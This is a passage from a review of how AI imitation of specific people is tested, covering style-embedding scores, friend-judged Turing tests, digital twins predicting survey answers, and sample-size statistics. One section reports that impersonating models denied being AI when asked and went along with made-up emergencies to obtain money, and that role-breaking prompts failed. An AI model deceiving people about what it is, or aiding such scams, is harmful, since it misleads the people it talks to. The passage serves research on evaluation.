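The 100 reviewers were the most consistent of the 2,144, as measured by LUAR-MUD. The selection rule required every pair of a reviewer's reviews to be less than 0.2648 apart, so the 32.5% pass rate should be compared with 100% for the reviewers' own writing. Each reviewer's six chosen reviews were 0.1313 apart on average, compared with the general same-author mean of 0.1967. With 0.1313 as the target, Gemini 3 Pro covered about 30% of the distance instead of 41%. If consistent people are easier to imitate, the pass rate for ordinary reviewers would probably be lower.

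The study covers only English product reviews from Amazon. Its results are poor evidence about emails or text messages, because genre mattered far more than the choice of model in Wang and colleagues' test of everyday authors.

A more serious weakness is that the same embedding, LUAR-MUD, was used to select the reviewers, set the threshold and score the imitations, so any flaw in it affects all three. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) found that style embeddings lost 38% of their accuracy between the easiest setting and one with model-written text, compared with 27% for measures that count shared word sequences and 11% for language-model judges. LUAR may also penalize text simply because a machine wrote it, as Zeng and Nini suspected. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* replies that LUAR must be more than an AI detector, because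 it can still tell which author a generated text was meant to imitate. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't rule out a penalty that applies to all generated text.

### Checks to add

Testers should score imitations against texts by the target that the model has not seen. Gupta and Ishihara scored each generated review against the three reviews in its prompt, which rewards copying as much as possible. They could instead have used the reviewer's other three reviews, which were not in that prompt.

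How much a score rises when the model has seen the comparison texts depends on the method. Jung and An (2026), in *SeenRef*, fine-tuned a model on eight texts by each of 160 English-language authors. When they used the training texts for comparison, LUAR scored the model's output as closer to the author than the author's own writing. With unseen texts, this difference disappeared. They detected no such inflation on LUAR when they only put the samples in a prompt. However, Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026), in *Beating the Style Detector*, found that their prompted models' advantage over AI drafts that people had edited to sound like themselves fell from 1.18 to 1.02 standard deviations when the comparison text was hidden from the models.

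Every test also needs an overlap count, with a human baseline for the same amount of text. If the overlap is high, the tester should mask the shared passages and score the text again. But a low count doesn't prove that the score is sound. In a Korean experiment, Jung and An found about the same score inflation in a model that reproduced its training texts in 1.7% of cases as in one that did so in 95.5%. Masking shared passages reduced the inflation but didn't remove it.

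Models can score high without copying. Maier and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 one short sample from each of 81 people and hid the text used for comparison. On LUAR-MUD, the imitations averaged about 0.65 similarity to the hidden text, compared with 0.70 between two texts by the same person, and they reused very little wording from the samples. Both models are newer than the ones that wrote the Amazon reviews. The only drafts made without a sample came from an older model, o4-mini, so the sample may not account for all of the improvement over those drafts.

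A tester still needs a baseline in which the model sees no writing samples, and should also compare each imitation with the writing of people other than its target. *PersonalBench* did both for 50 bloggers, mainly with the open model Qwen 3 32B. Giving the model five samples raised the LUAR similarity only from 0.484 to 0.508. Generated texts averaged 0.497 with their targets and 0.459 with other bloggers, so there was some imitation. But real posts by two different bloggers averaged 0.626, so they were more alike on average than an imitation and its target.

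The instructions can also leak the target's style. When *PersonalBench* used the first sentence of the real post as the writing prompt, a language model judged 50% of texts made without samples to be by the same author. With a neutral summary instead, the figure was 22%.

Finally, the human and generated comparisons should use the same number of texts. Gupta and Ishihara set their threshold with pairs of single reviews but compared each imitation with three reviews. Combining texts can change similarity scores considerably. In *PersonalBench*, the average similarity between different bloggers was 0.398 for single posts and 0.626 for groups of five, so a threshold set on single posts would have accepted many groups by the wrong person.

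## Testing imitations on people who know the person

Neither a program that compares writing styles nor a stranger can check whether Marta is free on Saturday or would put a dog in kennels. The stranger can judge only whether a message sounds like somebody of her age and background. In *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) separates the question of whether a system behaves like one particular person from the question of whether it seems human at all. A chatbot playing an invented character can seem human without resembling anyone real.

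Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, gave strangers and acquaintances of the target the same task, and the two groups disagreed about which system was best. The strangers, who had read a short profile of the target, significantly preferred one system's replies to the target's own. That system looked up the target's old messages but was not fine-tuned on them. Acquaintances ranked the real replies first and the systems without fine-tuning last. A developer who tested only on strangers would have picked one of the systems that acquaintances ranked last.

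Three recent test designs therefore use judges who know the target. In the first, the judge has a single chat and decides whether the partner was the real person. In the second, the judge ranks several replies to the same question. In the third, the judge talks to the real person and an impostor at the same time.

### One chat at a time

For IMPersona, published in April 2025, Shi and colleagues recruited 114 judges and 12 targets. A judge chatted for three minutes with either a target they knew or a model imitating that target, starting from one of the prepared topics. The judge then rated the partner from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human) and gave a reason. Before the next chat, the researchers told the judge whether the partner had been the target or a model. They also delayed the models' replies to match the target's typing speed, so that judges couldn't identify a model by how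 fast it replied. The study produced more than 1,000 chats.

Three large models were given a short excerpt of the target's messages in their prompt. The others were versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, fine-tuned on the target's message history. All but one of the models in the table could also search layered summaries of the target's past conversations (labeled "memory").

| System | Writing supplied for style | Passed as the person | Rating, general topics | Rating, personal topics |
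|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 15–38 messages | 5.4% | 2.33 | 1.82 |
| o1, prompted | 15–38 messages | 12.5% | 1.77 | 2.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 15–38 messages | 25.0% | 2.79 | 3.06 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 500 examples | 25.4% | 3.08 | 2.53 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 4,000 examples | 35.1% | 2.81 | 4.11 |
| Llama, fine-tuned, no memory | about 13,000 examples | 42.1% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
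| Llama, fine-tuned | about 13,000 examples | 44.4% | 3.19 | 4.17 |
| The real person | – | 70.5% | 4.39 | 5.05 |

The judges recognized the people they knew as human in 70.5% of chats. The models' scores should be compared with that figure, since even a perfect imitation could not be expected to reach 100%. A 50% benchmark is not useful here either, because the judges saw only one partner at a time and could call every one of them a machine.

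The best fine-tuned model beat the best prompted one by 19 points, about three times the standard error of the difference. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because that calculation treats every chat as independent and each judge had about nine, but the gap is still unlikely to be due to chance.

It is much less clear that fine-tuning caused the gap. The prompted models saw a few dozen of the target's messages, while the best fine-tuned model was trained on about 13,000 replies. With 500 examples, Llama scored about the same as Claude. Its lead of 0.4 points is too small to support Shi and colleagues' conclusion that 500 examples can be enough to exceed the best prompted models. A fairer comparison would give both kinds of model the same writing. The 13,000 replies average about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, or roughly 256,000 tokens in total, which some models could already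 take in a single prompt at the time.

The pass rate was only two points higher with memory, well within the margin of error. The ratings suggest that memory helped the fine-tuned model on personal topics but made it slightly worse on general ones, where it sometimes brought up irrelevant details it remembered.

Shi and colleagues also report inconsistent numbers. They list 93 chats for the version without memory, but no whole number of passes out of 93 gives the reported 42.11%, while 48 out of 114 does. The exact error margins are therefore uncertain.

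For anyone recruiting judges, the study's most useful finding is that how often a judge texted the target and how much experience they had with AI predicted their accuracy, but how close they were to the target did not. Even friends and siblings struggled if they rarely texted the target. Most of the judges were computer science students in their early twenties, who probably knew more than most people about how chatbots write.

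### Ranking replies to the same question

Guo and colleagues published the Individual Turing Test in March 2026. A volunteer gave them about 72,000 private messages spanning ten years and answered 60 questions. Half were everyday chat, such as what news the volunteer had seen recently, and half asked for opinions and preferences. Five systems built on Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, answered the same questions. One used only fine-tuning. Two used the model without fine-tuning and looked up old messages, one through standard retrieval and the other through a memory system called A-Mem. The last two added fine-tuning, one to each of these lookup methods.

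The judges saw the real reply and the five imitations in random order and ranked them by how likely the volunteer was to have written each one. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and the other five were the strangers with the profile. Immediate relatives could not take part.

The friends ranked the real replies first more often than those of any system. They also ranked them significantly above the replies of the best imitation, which combined fine-tuning with A-Mem (p = 0.006). The combined systems did best among the imitations, followed by fine-tuning alone. In head-to-head comparisons, fine-tuning plus retrieval outranked retrieval alone 69% of the time and fine-tuning alone 61%.

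Fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, while looking things up helped most with opinions. When asked to choose between big and small cities, the volunteer chose big ones. The system with only fine-tuning answered, "Ah, that's a tough one. Both have their own appeal!" The version that could also look things up in A-Mem said small cities were too slow for it, and its reply ranked best on average among the five imitations.

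The main weakness is that the study used a single volunteer, so even very small p-values are very little evidence about anyone else. Retrieval might help far more when imitating someone with strong opinions and a plain writing style. Testing single replies also can't show whether a system repeats itself or loses track of the conversation after five messages.

The researchers varied how many years of messages the best system could consult. Its wording came closer to the real replies as the history grew to about eight years. Messages older than that did not help and may have made the match slightly worse. The researchers measured this only with programs that count shared words and phrases, so it is unclear whether the friends would have noticed the difference.

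### The real person and an impostor in the same chat

The Personal Imitation Game puts three people who know one another, or two people and a machine, into one chat room. The target behaves naturally, the impersonator pretends to be the target, and the interrogator has up to ten minutes to decide which is which. Wellyanto and colleagues gave the players a task to discuss, such as getting a baby elephant down from the roof of a skyscraper. They banned personal questions unrelated to it, such as what someone got for their birthday, because the answers could give away who the target was.

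The first 30 rounds involved only people, in ten groups of three friends. The interrogators picked the right friend 17 times, or 57%, which is not distinguishable from guessing. If friends can barely tell one another from an impostor while planning an elephant rescue, fooling them in that task is a fairly easy test for a machine.

The machine imitated the paper's lead author. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro without fine-tuning and searched an archive of 434,085 messages for the 50 passages most relevant to the chat. The prompt also included his scores on a personality test, his description of his writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography. An impostor would seldom get that much help from the victim, so the result is better evidence about assistants that imitate a willing person than about fraud.

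The judges were 20 friends who had known the author for 2 to 13 years, and they believed all the players were human. In the first round, the friends were in pairs. The machine took the author's place while one friend tried to impersonate him, and the other friend, the interrogator, had to identify the real author. Seven of the ten interrogators chose the machine. In the last round, each of the 20 friends chatted with both the author and the machine, and 13 correctly chose the author.

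The machine was chosen in 70% of the rounds against a friend and 35% of those against the author. Wellyanto and colleagues warn against reading much into the drop, because the rounds also differed in other ways. By the last round, every judge had already read the machine's messages, and half had themselves spent a round impersonating the author. The author was also answering two chats at once, while a separate copy of the machine handled each. The number of rounds is a larger problem.

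### Why 13 out of 20 proves little

Suppose the 20 friends had simply guessed. The chance that at least 13 of them would pick the author is

P(X ≥ 13) = [C(20, 13) + C(20, 14) + … + C(20, 20)] / 2²⁰ = 137,980 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.13

C(20, 13) is the number of ways to choose which 13 of the 20 friends are right, and 2²⁰ is the number of possible patterns of right and wrong answers. A two-sided test also counts results with seven or fewer correct answers, which doubles the figure to 0.26. If all 20 friends guessed by tossing a coin, they would produce a result at least this uneven about one time in four.

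The same calculation gives 0.34 for 7 correct answers out of 10. The study would have needed 15 correct answers out of 20, or 9 out of 10, to reach the usual 5% significance level.

None of this shows that the machine was as convincing as the author. The 95% confidence interval for the friends' success rate runs from 43% to 82%, so they may have been guessing or may be able to spot the author four times out of five. A study this small also has little power, meaning it is unlikely to detect a real difference. If friends could pick the author 65% of the time, a study with 20 rounds would reach the required 15 correct picks only about a quarter of the time.

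How many rounds would be enough? The usual target is 80% power. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of a statistics handbook from the US standards agency, covers this kind of problem with an approximation based on the normal distribution:

n = [ (z₁ √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

Here p₀ is the rate for guessing, 0.5, and p₁ is the true rate the tester wants to be able to detect, 0.65. The values z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84 correspond to a two-sided 5% test and 80% power. The square roots are 0.5 and about 0.477, so

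n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.477) / 0.15 ]² ≈ (1.381 / 0.15)² ≈ 85

The number of rounds needed depends slightly on the method. Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Test 1 Proportion*, an online calculator, uses a slightly different approximation and gives 80. An exact binomial test, the kind Wellyanto and colleagues used, needs about 90. With any of these methods, the tester needs at least four times as many rounds as the study had.

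These figures assume the rounds are independent, so 90 judges playing once are better than 10 playing nine times. They also apply to only one target. Ninety rounds with one man's friends would be enough to tell whether his friends can spot this imitation of him, but a claim about people in general would need many targets.

Showing that an imitation is indistinguishable from the person is harder than showing that people can tell them apart, because a result that isn't significant may only mean that the study was too small. One approach is to decide in advance how far from 50% still counts as indistinguishable, then run enough rounds for the whole confidence interval to fit inside that range. Narrowing the interval to ten points either side of 50% takes about 96 rounds.

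Small samples also distort summary scores. Brunet proposes measuring how well judges can tell the imitation from the real person as |2a − 1|, where a is the share of correct answers. Getting half the answers right gives 0 and perfect detection gives 1, so 13 out of 20 gives 0.30. Because the score can't go below 0, lucky and unlucky streaks both raise it, and judges who only guessed would average about 0.18 over 20 rounds. Testers who report this score should also report the average score from guessing over the same number of rounds.

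### What gave the imitations away

The machine in the Personal Imitation Game often copied the right habits but overdid them. One friend complained of too many emojis. Another noticed the same greeting three times in the same format, and a third said the real person used a particular cheer but saved it for the end of a conversation. Similarly, Shi and colleagues found the prompted models too enthusiastic. Claude picked up the target's abbreviations and casual phrasing quite well but sounded far too keen.

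Six of the author's friends also complained that the model repeated itself, even though its prompt included an instruction not to. Some noticed that it tended to sum up everything anyone had said in one long final message. The model was also too agreeable. When one friend called it incompetent, it didn't react, though the real author would have pushed back. This may be partly because the prompt included an instruction to stay on topic.

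The fine-tuned models in IMPersona were less polished and more like the target, but they changed the subject or their opinion without warning. Shi and colleagues suspect that this comes from the training data. Real friends often switch topics because something has just happened in their lives, and a model trained on their messages can learn to switch topics without such a reason.

Facts about shared experiences helped the judges more than other facts. One friend correctly picked the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had gone for a bachelor party. The model was given the same exchange but didn't follow up on it. It seldom made facts up. In another chat, it mentioned an Egyptian temple in a New York museum for no apparent reason, and the friend wondered whether the author had ever been to New York.

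Shi and colleagues report in IMPersona that judges who asked about current events or the target's surroundings consistently caught the models. A question about the latest Super Bowl halftime show was enough, because the models knew nothing from after their training and couldn't look anything up. Such questions are less reliable now, because a model with web search can describe the halftime show, and one with access to the target's messages can find out where the target was last week. A better question now is about something the judge and the target did together and never wrote down.

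Asking "Are you AI?" didn't work because the models stayed in character. They eventually went along even with made-up emergencies to get money. Trick prompts meant to break a chatbot out of its role were also unreliable, partly because the judges knew only old ones. In the Personal Imitation Game, none of the people who suspected a machine mentioned its response time. The researchers had built in delays, and the machine's typical reply took about as long as a person's.

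All this evidence about cues comes from what judges said afterwards, and nobody has counted how often each cue led to the right answer. Some cues clearly mislead people. Five of the seven friends who chose the machine over the author said they had relied on writing style. Judges can also explain away a wrong fact. In one IMPersona chat, a fine-tuned model wrote that it had given up photography. The judge couldn't remember the target taking it up, but rated the model 6 out of 7 for humanness. In another chat, the model wrote that it had skipped a huge number of classes, then that it had skipped none, and was rated 7.

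### Choices for the tester

Live chats suit tests of systems that will hold conversations, such as memorial chatbots. Judges can follow up on an odd answer, and faults such as repetition have time to appear. But every chat is different, so a system may do badly because its judge happened to ask a hard question. Ranking ready-made replies avoids this, since every judge sees the same text. It is also cheaper and makes several versions of a system easy to compare. Tests that cover only opinions, like those of digital twins, may not need human judges.

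Neither method reveals much about how people judge an imitation after long exposure to it. Brunet knows of no study in which judges dealt with an imitation over weeks or months, and proposes tests lasting up to half a year. The gap matters most for memorial chatbots and for assistants that write to the same colleagues every day, because the faults in these imitations may only become noticeable after dozens of messages.

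Judges in IMPersona knew that they might be talking to a machine, which probably made them suspicious of real people too. In *Panza*, Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with email. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the emails of several volunteers. For each volunteer, someone who knew them read 20 messages after being warned that a computer had written some. These readers found 24% of the genuine emails suspicious, compared with 28% of those from a model trained on most of the writer's emails, 32% from a model trained on only 75 emails, and 64% from the same model without fine-tuning.

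The fine-tuned imitations thus did nearly as well as real emails, but each percentage comes from 25 emails, so the difference between 24% and 32% is two emails. Results also varied widely between writers. Of the seven emails that readers found suspicious from the model with more training data, five were imitations of one person, whose reader rejected all five. For the other four writers, readers were less suspicious of this model's emails (2 out of 20) than of the genuine ones (5 out of 20). A tester should report results for each target as well as the average.

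Judges who haven't been warned about a possible imitation are a better guide to what would happen in ordinary life, where people usually assume that a message from a friend is from the friend. Judges in the Personal Imitation Game were partly warned, because they knew that one of the players was lying but didn't know about the machine. When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 judges said they had suspected it. The question may have prompted some of them, and nobody asked it after a game with only human players, so the number of false alarms is unknown. Testing without a warning also means deceiving the judges, so it requires ethical review beforehand and an explanation afterwards.

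A human impersonator is an expensive baseline, but it is the only one of these designs that shows whether the model adds anything to what a friend of the target could already do. This is often what matters most for fraud. The tester still needs the target as an upper baseline and, as in the authorship tests, a model without personal data as a lower one. Wellyanto and colleagues did not include a model without personal data, and they accept that the basic model's general conversational ability might explain much of their result.

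The last choice is how to handle data about people who aren't in the experiment. Shi and colleagues used messages only if both sides of the conversation had agreed, and had the owners of the data process it themselves. Wellyanto and colleagues used a message archive involving 2,949 other people who had not explicitly consented. They removed names, kept the raw messages on the author's own device, had a facilitator watch every game for leaks and destroyed the data at the end. Their university's ethics board approved the study. These precautions are serious but don't amount to consent, and nobody can repeat the experiment because the archive was destroyed.

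Outside research, ChatGPT's access to message archives drew objections on behalf of users' correspondents. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search a Mac user's text messages, draft replies and send them. According to *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026), OpenAI says the plugin reads messages only when a request calls for them and that their content stays on the user's computer by default.

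The cleanest solution is for the tester to ask both sides for permission, although this shrinks the archive and may leave out people who have died or lost touch. A compromise is to keep only the messages the target sent. In the lead author's archive, that would have left 39% of the messages, enough to learn a good deal about his style. But it would also have removed the questions he was answering, and his own messages would still have contained things other people had told him in confidence.

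## Testing whether a model answers as the person would

A test of a digital twin begins with a real person's answers to an interview or a long questionnaire. The tester sets aside some of the answers and puts the rest in a model's prompt. The model then answers the held-out questions as that person, and the tester checks how well its answers match the person's own.

Published results range from near success to near failure. Much of the difference comes from what researchers compare the model's score with.

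### Allowing for people's own inconsistency

People don't always give the same answer twice, so a model that misses some of a person's answers may still do as well as the person would when asked again. To measure how consistent people are, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave 2,058 Americans 500 questions over three weeks in *Twin-2K-500*, then repeated 88 of them two to four weeks later. The repeated questions came from well-known experiments on judgment and a survey about prices. GPT-4.1 mini predicted each person's original answers to those 88 questions from their other answers.

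On yes/no questions, a prediction scored 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. On the others, it earned partial credit for being close:

accuracy = 1 − |model's answer − person's answer| / range of possible answers

If someone chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model chose 6, the score would be 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. The twins averaged 71.72%, while the people matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of 81.72%. Normalized accuracy divides one by the other:

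normalized accuracy = model's accuracy / person's retest accuracy = 71.72 / 81.72 ≈ 0.88

(The published figure is 87.67%, although dividing these two averages gives 87.76%.)

The twins' score of 88% overstates how close they came to the people themselves, because random guessing had a normalized accuracy of 72% (59.17% before normalization). The twins closed only 56% of the gap between guessing and the retest.

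The retest isn't a true maximum either. Suppose people state their real opinion on a yes/no question 90% of the time and otherwise give the opposite answer by mistake. Two of their answers will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, but a model that always gave their real opinions would match 90% of their answers, so its normalized accuracy would be 90/82, or about 110%.

Some of the twins' answers failed to match the real participants' because they were too accurate. One question asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, and 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54. An irrelevant number shown beforehand pulled the real participants' guesses up or down, but not the twins'.

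### What a two-hour interview adds

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that personal data helps. An AI interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 US adults, asking about their life stories and views on social issues. The participants also took the General Social Survey (GSS), a widely used survey of American attitudes, and retook it two weeks later.

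In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 150 GSS questions as each participant and got credit only for choosing exactly the same option as the participant. The last column shows each average divided by the retest average.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Normalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
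| Model with demographics only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model with other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own retest | 79.5% | 100% |

Other papers quote different results because they cite earlier versions. Brunet gives 85% and warns that this figure is normalized, while *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives 86%. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives 83% for the interview alone and 86% for the interview and survey combined. None of these should be mixed with the figures in the table.

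The most useful baseline is the sample's most common answer, which requires no information about the individual. Demographics added only about one point to that baseline, but the interview added ten. With both, the model closed two thirds of the gap between the baseline and the retest.

A twin could also do well because the test questions had already come up in the interview. Park and colleagues therefore compared every interview question with every GSS question and removed 27 GSS items that overlapped. Even so, the interviews contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining items and information from which the model could infer the answers to about four in ten. If a participant mentioned being a full-time student, for example, the model could infer that they probably had no supervisor at work. Such inferences are a legitimate way to predict someone's answers, but an interview about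 other subjects would help less.

The participants' way of speaking had little effect on accuracy, which fell only from 69.4% to 68.7% when the researchers replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries. This supports treating answer prediction as separate from style imitation.

Personal data did not help predict people's choices in economic games played for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 using interview and survey answers, 0.27 using demographics, and 0.28 using the average choice as the prediction every time. When participants were retested, their choices differed from their original ones by an average of 0.21. A person's account of their values may therefore be a poor guide to what they will do with money.

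Three of the researchers are cofounders of Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds equity in it. The team collected the data before the company was founded and made the revisions afterwards. The interviews are not public, so outsiders can't repeat the most important part of the test.

### Weaker results on new questions

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies that measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes towards hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions as each person, with that person's earlier answers in its prompt. The accuracy measure again gave partial credit for near misses.

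| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving a model 500 of a person's answers raised its accuracy by only 1.4 points over a model with no personal data. The gain over a model given only demographics was not statistically significant.

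The correlation measures whether the twins differed from one another in the same way as the people did. It would be close to 1 if the participants who were most worried about hiring algorithms had the most worried twins. The average of about 0.20 is weak, though better than the 0.145 for demographics. The model with no personal data scored above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, which changed both the participants' answers and the model's.

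The twins also differed from one another less than the participants did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, their answers were closer to those of a model with no personal data than to the participants' own. Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation from any set-up was 0.232.

Park and colleagues later repeated the comparison with a generic model on 200 of their own participants. Twins with interview and survey data agreed with their own person 73% of the time and with the generic model 64% of the time. For twins with only demographics, the figures were 61% and 75%. On GSS questions with ordered answers, the better twins' correlation with the participants was 0.64, compared with 0.76 for the participants' retest. (These estimates correct for the small number of answer options, so they are not directly comparable with 0.20.)

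The newer model may explain some of the improvement, but the questions probably contributed too. The GSS covers politics, religion and family, which the interview and the other survey questions also touched on. Peng and colleagues chose topics further from the data they had. Their data are public, so running Claude Opus 5.5 on the same 164 outcomes would help separate these explanations.

### How a model can score 80% without knowing anyone

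High accuracy and weak correlation can both be true of the same twins. Suppose a survey asks 100 people whether they would ever leave a dog in kennels. Eighty say yes, and Marta is one of the 20 who say no. When the survey repeats the question two weeks later, 90 people give the same answer as before. Three models might then score as follows:

| Model's answers | Accuracy | Normalized accuracy | Correlation |
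|---|---|---|---|
| Yes for everyone | 80% | 89% | 0 |
| No for 20 people, correctly for 7 | 74% | 82% | 0.19 |
| No for 20 people, correctly for 15 | 90% | 100% | 0.69 |

The model that says yes for everyone knows nothing about anyone, yet its normalized accuracy is 89%. All its errors fall on Marta and the others who disagree with the majority, who are the people a twin most needs personal data to predict. (Its correlation is strictly undefined because its answers never vary, but Peng and colleagues count such cases as zero.)

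The model that identifies seven of the dissenters has learned something about individuals, but it would have been more accurate if it had predicted the majority answer for everyone. Its results resemble the published ones, with a normalized accuracy above 80% and a correlation of about 0.2.

Measuring error on a rating scale can likewise hide what a model predicts correctly about individuals. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people rate their lack of control as 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that predicts 3 for both and a model that predicts 3 and 5 are each off by one point per person, but only the second correctly predicts who feels less in control.

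Models often do worse than baselines that ignore the individual. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports that the other participants' average answer beat language models' predictions in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. (That paper also uses the term "normalized accuracy", but for a score that involves no retest.) In *PrivacySIM* (2026), the most common answer to questions about privacy was right 48.8% of the time, compared with 40.4% for the best model given personal data, although the two set-ups differed. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) gave four models only demographics, and none beat a simple table of how similar people usually answer the General Social Survey.

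These baselines have an advantage because they use other people's answers to the very question being tested. A model could have a lot of accurate information about Marta and still do worse than a baseline because it wrongly estimates how most people feel about kennels. Doing worse doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing about individuals, but a model that can't beat a baseline is a poor substitute for asking a few other people.

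### Two kinds of correlation

A tester can calculate the correlation between twins' and participants' answers across people or across questions. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) calls the correlation across people an item-level correlation. It compares all the participants' answers to a single question with their twins' answers. A participant-profile correlation compares one person's answers across many questions with those of that person's twin.

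A profile correlation can be high even when the model has no information about the person. Almost everyone agrees more strongly that family matters than that littering is fine, so a model that always gives the average answers will correlate well with nearly everyone. Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues calculated their correlations across questions. For personality scores, twins with only demographics had a correlation of 0.73, but their average error of 0.65 was the same as the error from giving every participant the sample's average scores.

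Averages can also hide failures on unusual people. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had four older models, including GPT-4, use people's Facebook posts to answer a 60-item personality questionnaire as those people would. The models' answers were not consistently better with the posts than without them. The models did best on people who scored near the middle of each trait. For people with very high or very low scores, the models' answers often stayed near the centre of the scale or did well at only one end.

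### Public figures and archived interviews

For public figures, a tester can use interviews that already exist. Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *InterviewSim*, collected 671,424 questions and answers from interviews with 1,000 public figures, an average of 11.5 hours per person. They used the oldest 80% of each person's interviews as source material and the newest 20% for testing. In the main comparison, GPT-4.1 imitated 100 of these people.

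On multiple-choice questions about facts from the newer interviews, the model scored 85.9% when the prompt gave only the person's name and 89.3% when it included 1,000 earlier questions and answers. So most of the score didn't depend on those earlier answers. The model may have memorized facts about these people, or the right options may have been easy to guess. A run without the name would help show which, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

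The interviews made more difference to the model's free-form answers. Three other models judged whether each answer contradicted what the person had said:

| Judge | Contradictions, name only | Contradictions, 1,000 earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.3% | 10.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.9% | 12.4% |

All three judges found fewer contradictions when the interviews were used, but the choice of judge changed the rate more than the interviews did. A contradiction rate is therefore meaningful only when compared with another from the same judge. Contradictions were most common on questions about plain facts such as age or education (roughly 16% to 23%) and rarest on values (below 3.5%). Vague statements about values are hard to contradict, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean the model understood people's values better.

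The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on each person's interviews. Compared with putting 100 examples in the prompt, fine-tuning raised multiple-choice accuracy from 75.4% to 79.0%, but it also raised the rate of contradictions from 13.8% to 16.6%.

### Choosing a reply, writing one and acting repeatedly

Models are better at recognizing a person's reply than at writing one. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) showed models someone's earlier messages, then had them either choose that person's real reply from four options or write one. For written replies, GPT-5 judged whether the new text fitted the person better than three wrong options. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 76.2% when choosing and 47.9% when writing, where guessing would give 25%.

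Those averages include characters from novels, on whom Claude scored 90.2% when choosing. On real users of a Chinese microblog site, it scored 53.9% when choosing and 37.5% when writing. It scored 84.4% when choosing Telegram users' replies, but the paper describes the wrong options in two ways, as other people's real messages and as text by GPT-5. If GPT-5 wrote them, a model could pick the right reply just by spotting the human one.

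A digital twin that acts for someone also has to make a series of decisions. *How Far are LLMs from Being Our Digital Twins?* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents BehaviorChain, a test containing 15,846 actions by 1,001 people and characters from biographies and novels. The model reads a profile and the story so far, then chooses the next action from four options. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, was right 61.7% of the time for people in biographies and 53.1% for fictional characters.

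Normally the test corrects the story after every step, so a wrong choice doesn't affect the next one. When the researchers left the model's own choices in the story, accuracy fell from 52.8% to 42.0%. The models tested are old, and today's would probably score higher. A tester should still let errors build up this way, because nobody will correct an assistant after each decision in real use.

BehaviorChain doesn't measure what most people would do in the same situation, so a correct prediction may not depend on knowledge of the person. For example, a model needs no such knowledge to predict that the subject of a biography ran from a burning house.

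### What to report

Testers who want to know how well a model imitates individuals should mainly report the item-level correlation between the model's answers and people's actual answers, calculated across people for each question and then averaged over the questions. A model that gives everyone the same answer gets no credit on this measure, however popular that answer is. Testers should also run the model without personal data, because Peng and colleagues found that different versions of a question can produce a small correlation on their own.

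A twin that always answers one point too high can correlate perfectly with the person without getting a single answer right. The report should therefore also give the twin's raw accuracy, the accuracy of guessing the population's average or most common answer, and how accurately the person reproduces their own answers on a retest. Normalized accuracy alone leaves out the population baseline, so readers can't tell whether 88% reflects knowledge of the person or of people in general.

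A tester with only one target can't calculate a correlation across people, but can calculate one across many questions. For each question, the tester subtracts the population's average answer from the target's answer and from the model's, as *Item-Mean Surrogates* does for whole samples, and then correlates the two sets of differences. Suppose people rate kennels 3.8 out of 5 on average, Marta rates them 1, and the model imitating her rates them 2. The differences are −2.8 and −1.8, so the model has correctly predicted that Marta likes kennels less than the average person does. If the model had answered 3.8, its difference would be zero, and it would get no credit for matching the average.

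## How readers judge imitations of famous writers and politicians

Few readers have met a famous novelist or politician, so most can judge an imitation only against the person's public work or what they have heard about the person. Researchers have asked such readers which text they prefer, which is closer to the person's style, and whether the person really wrote or said a given text.

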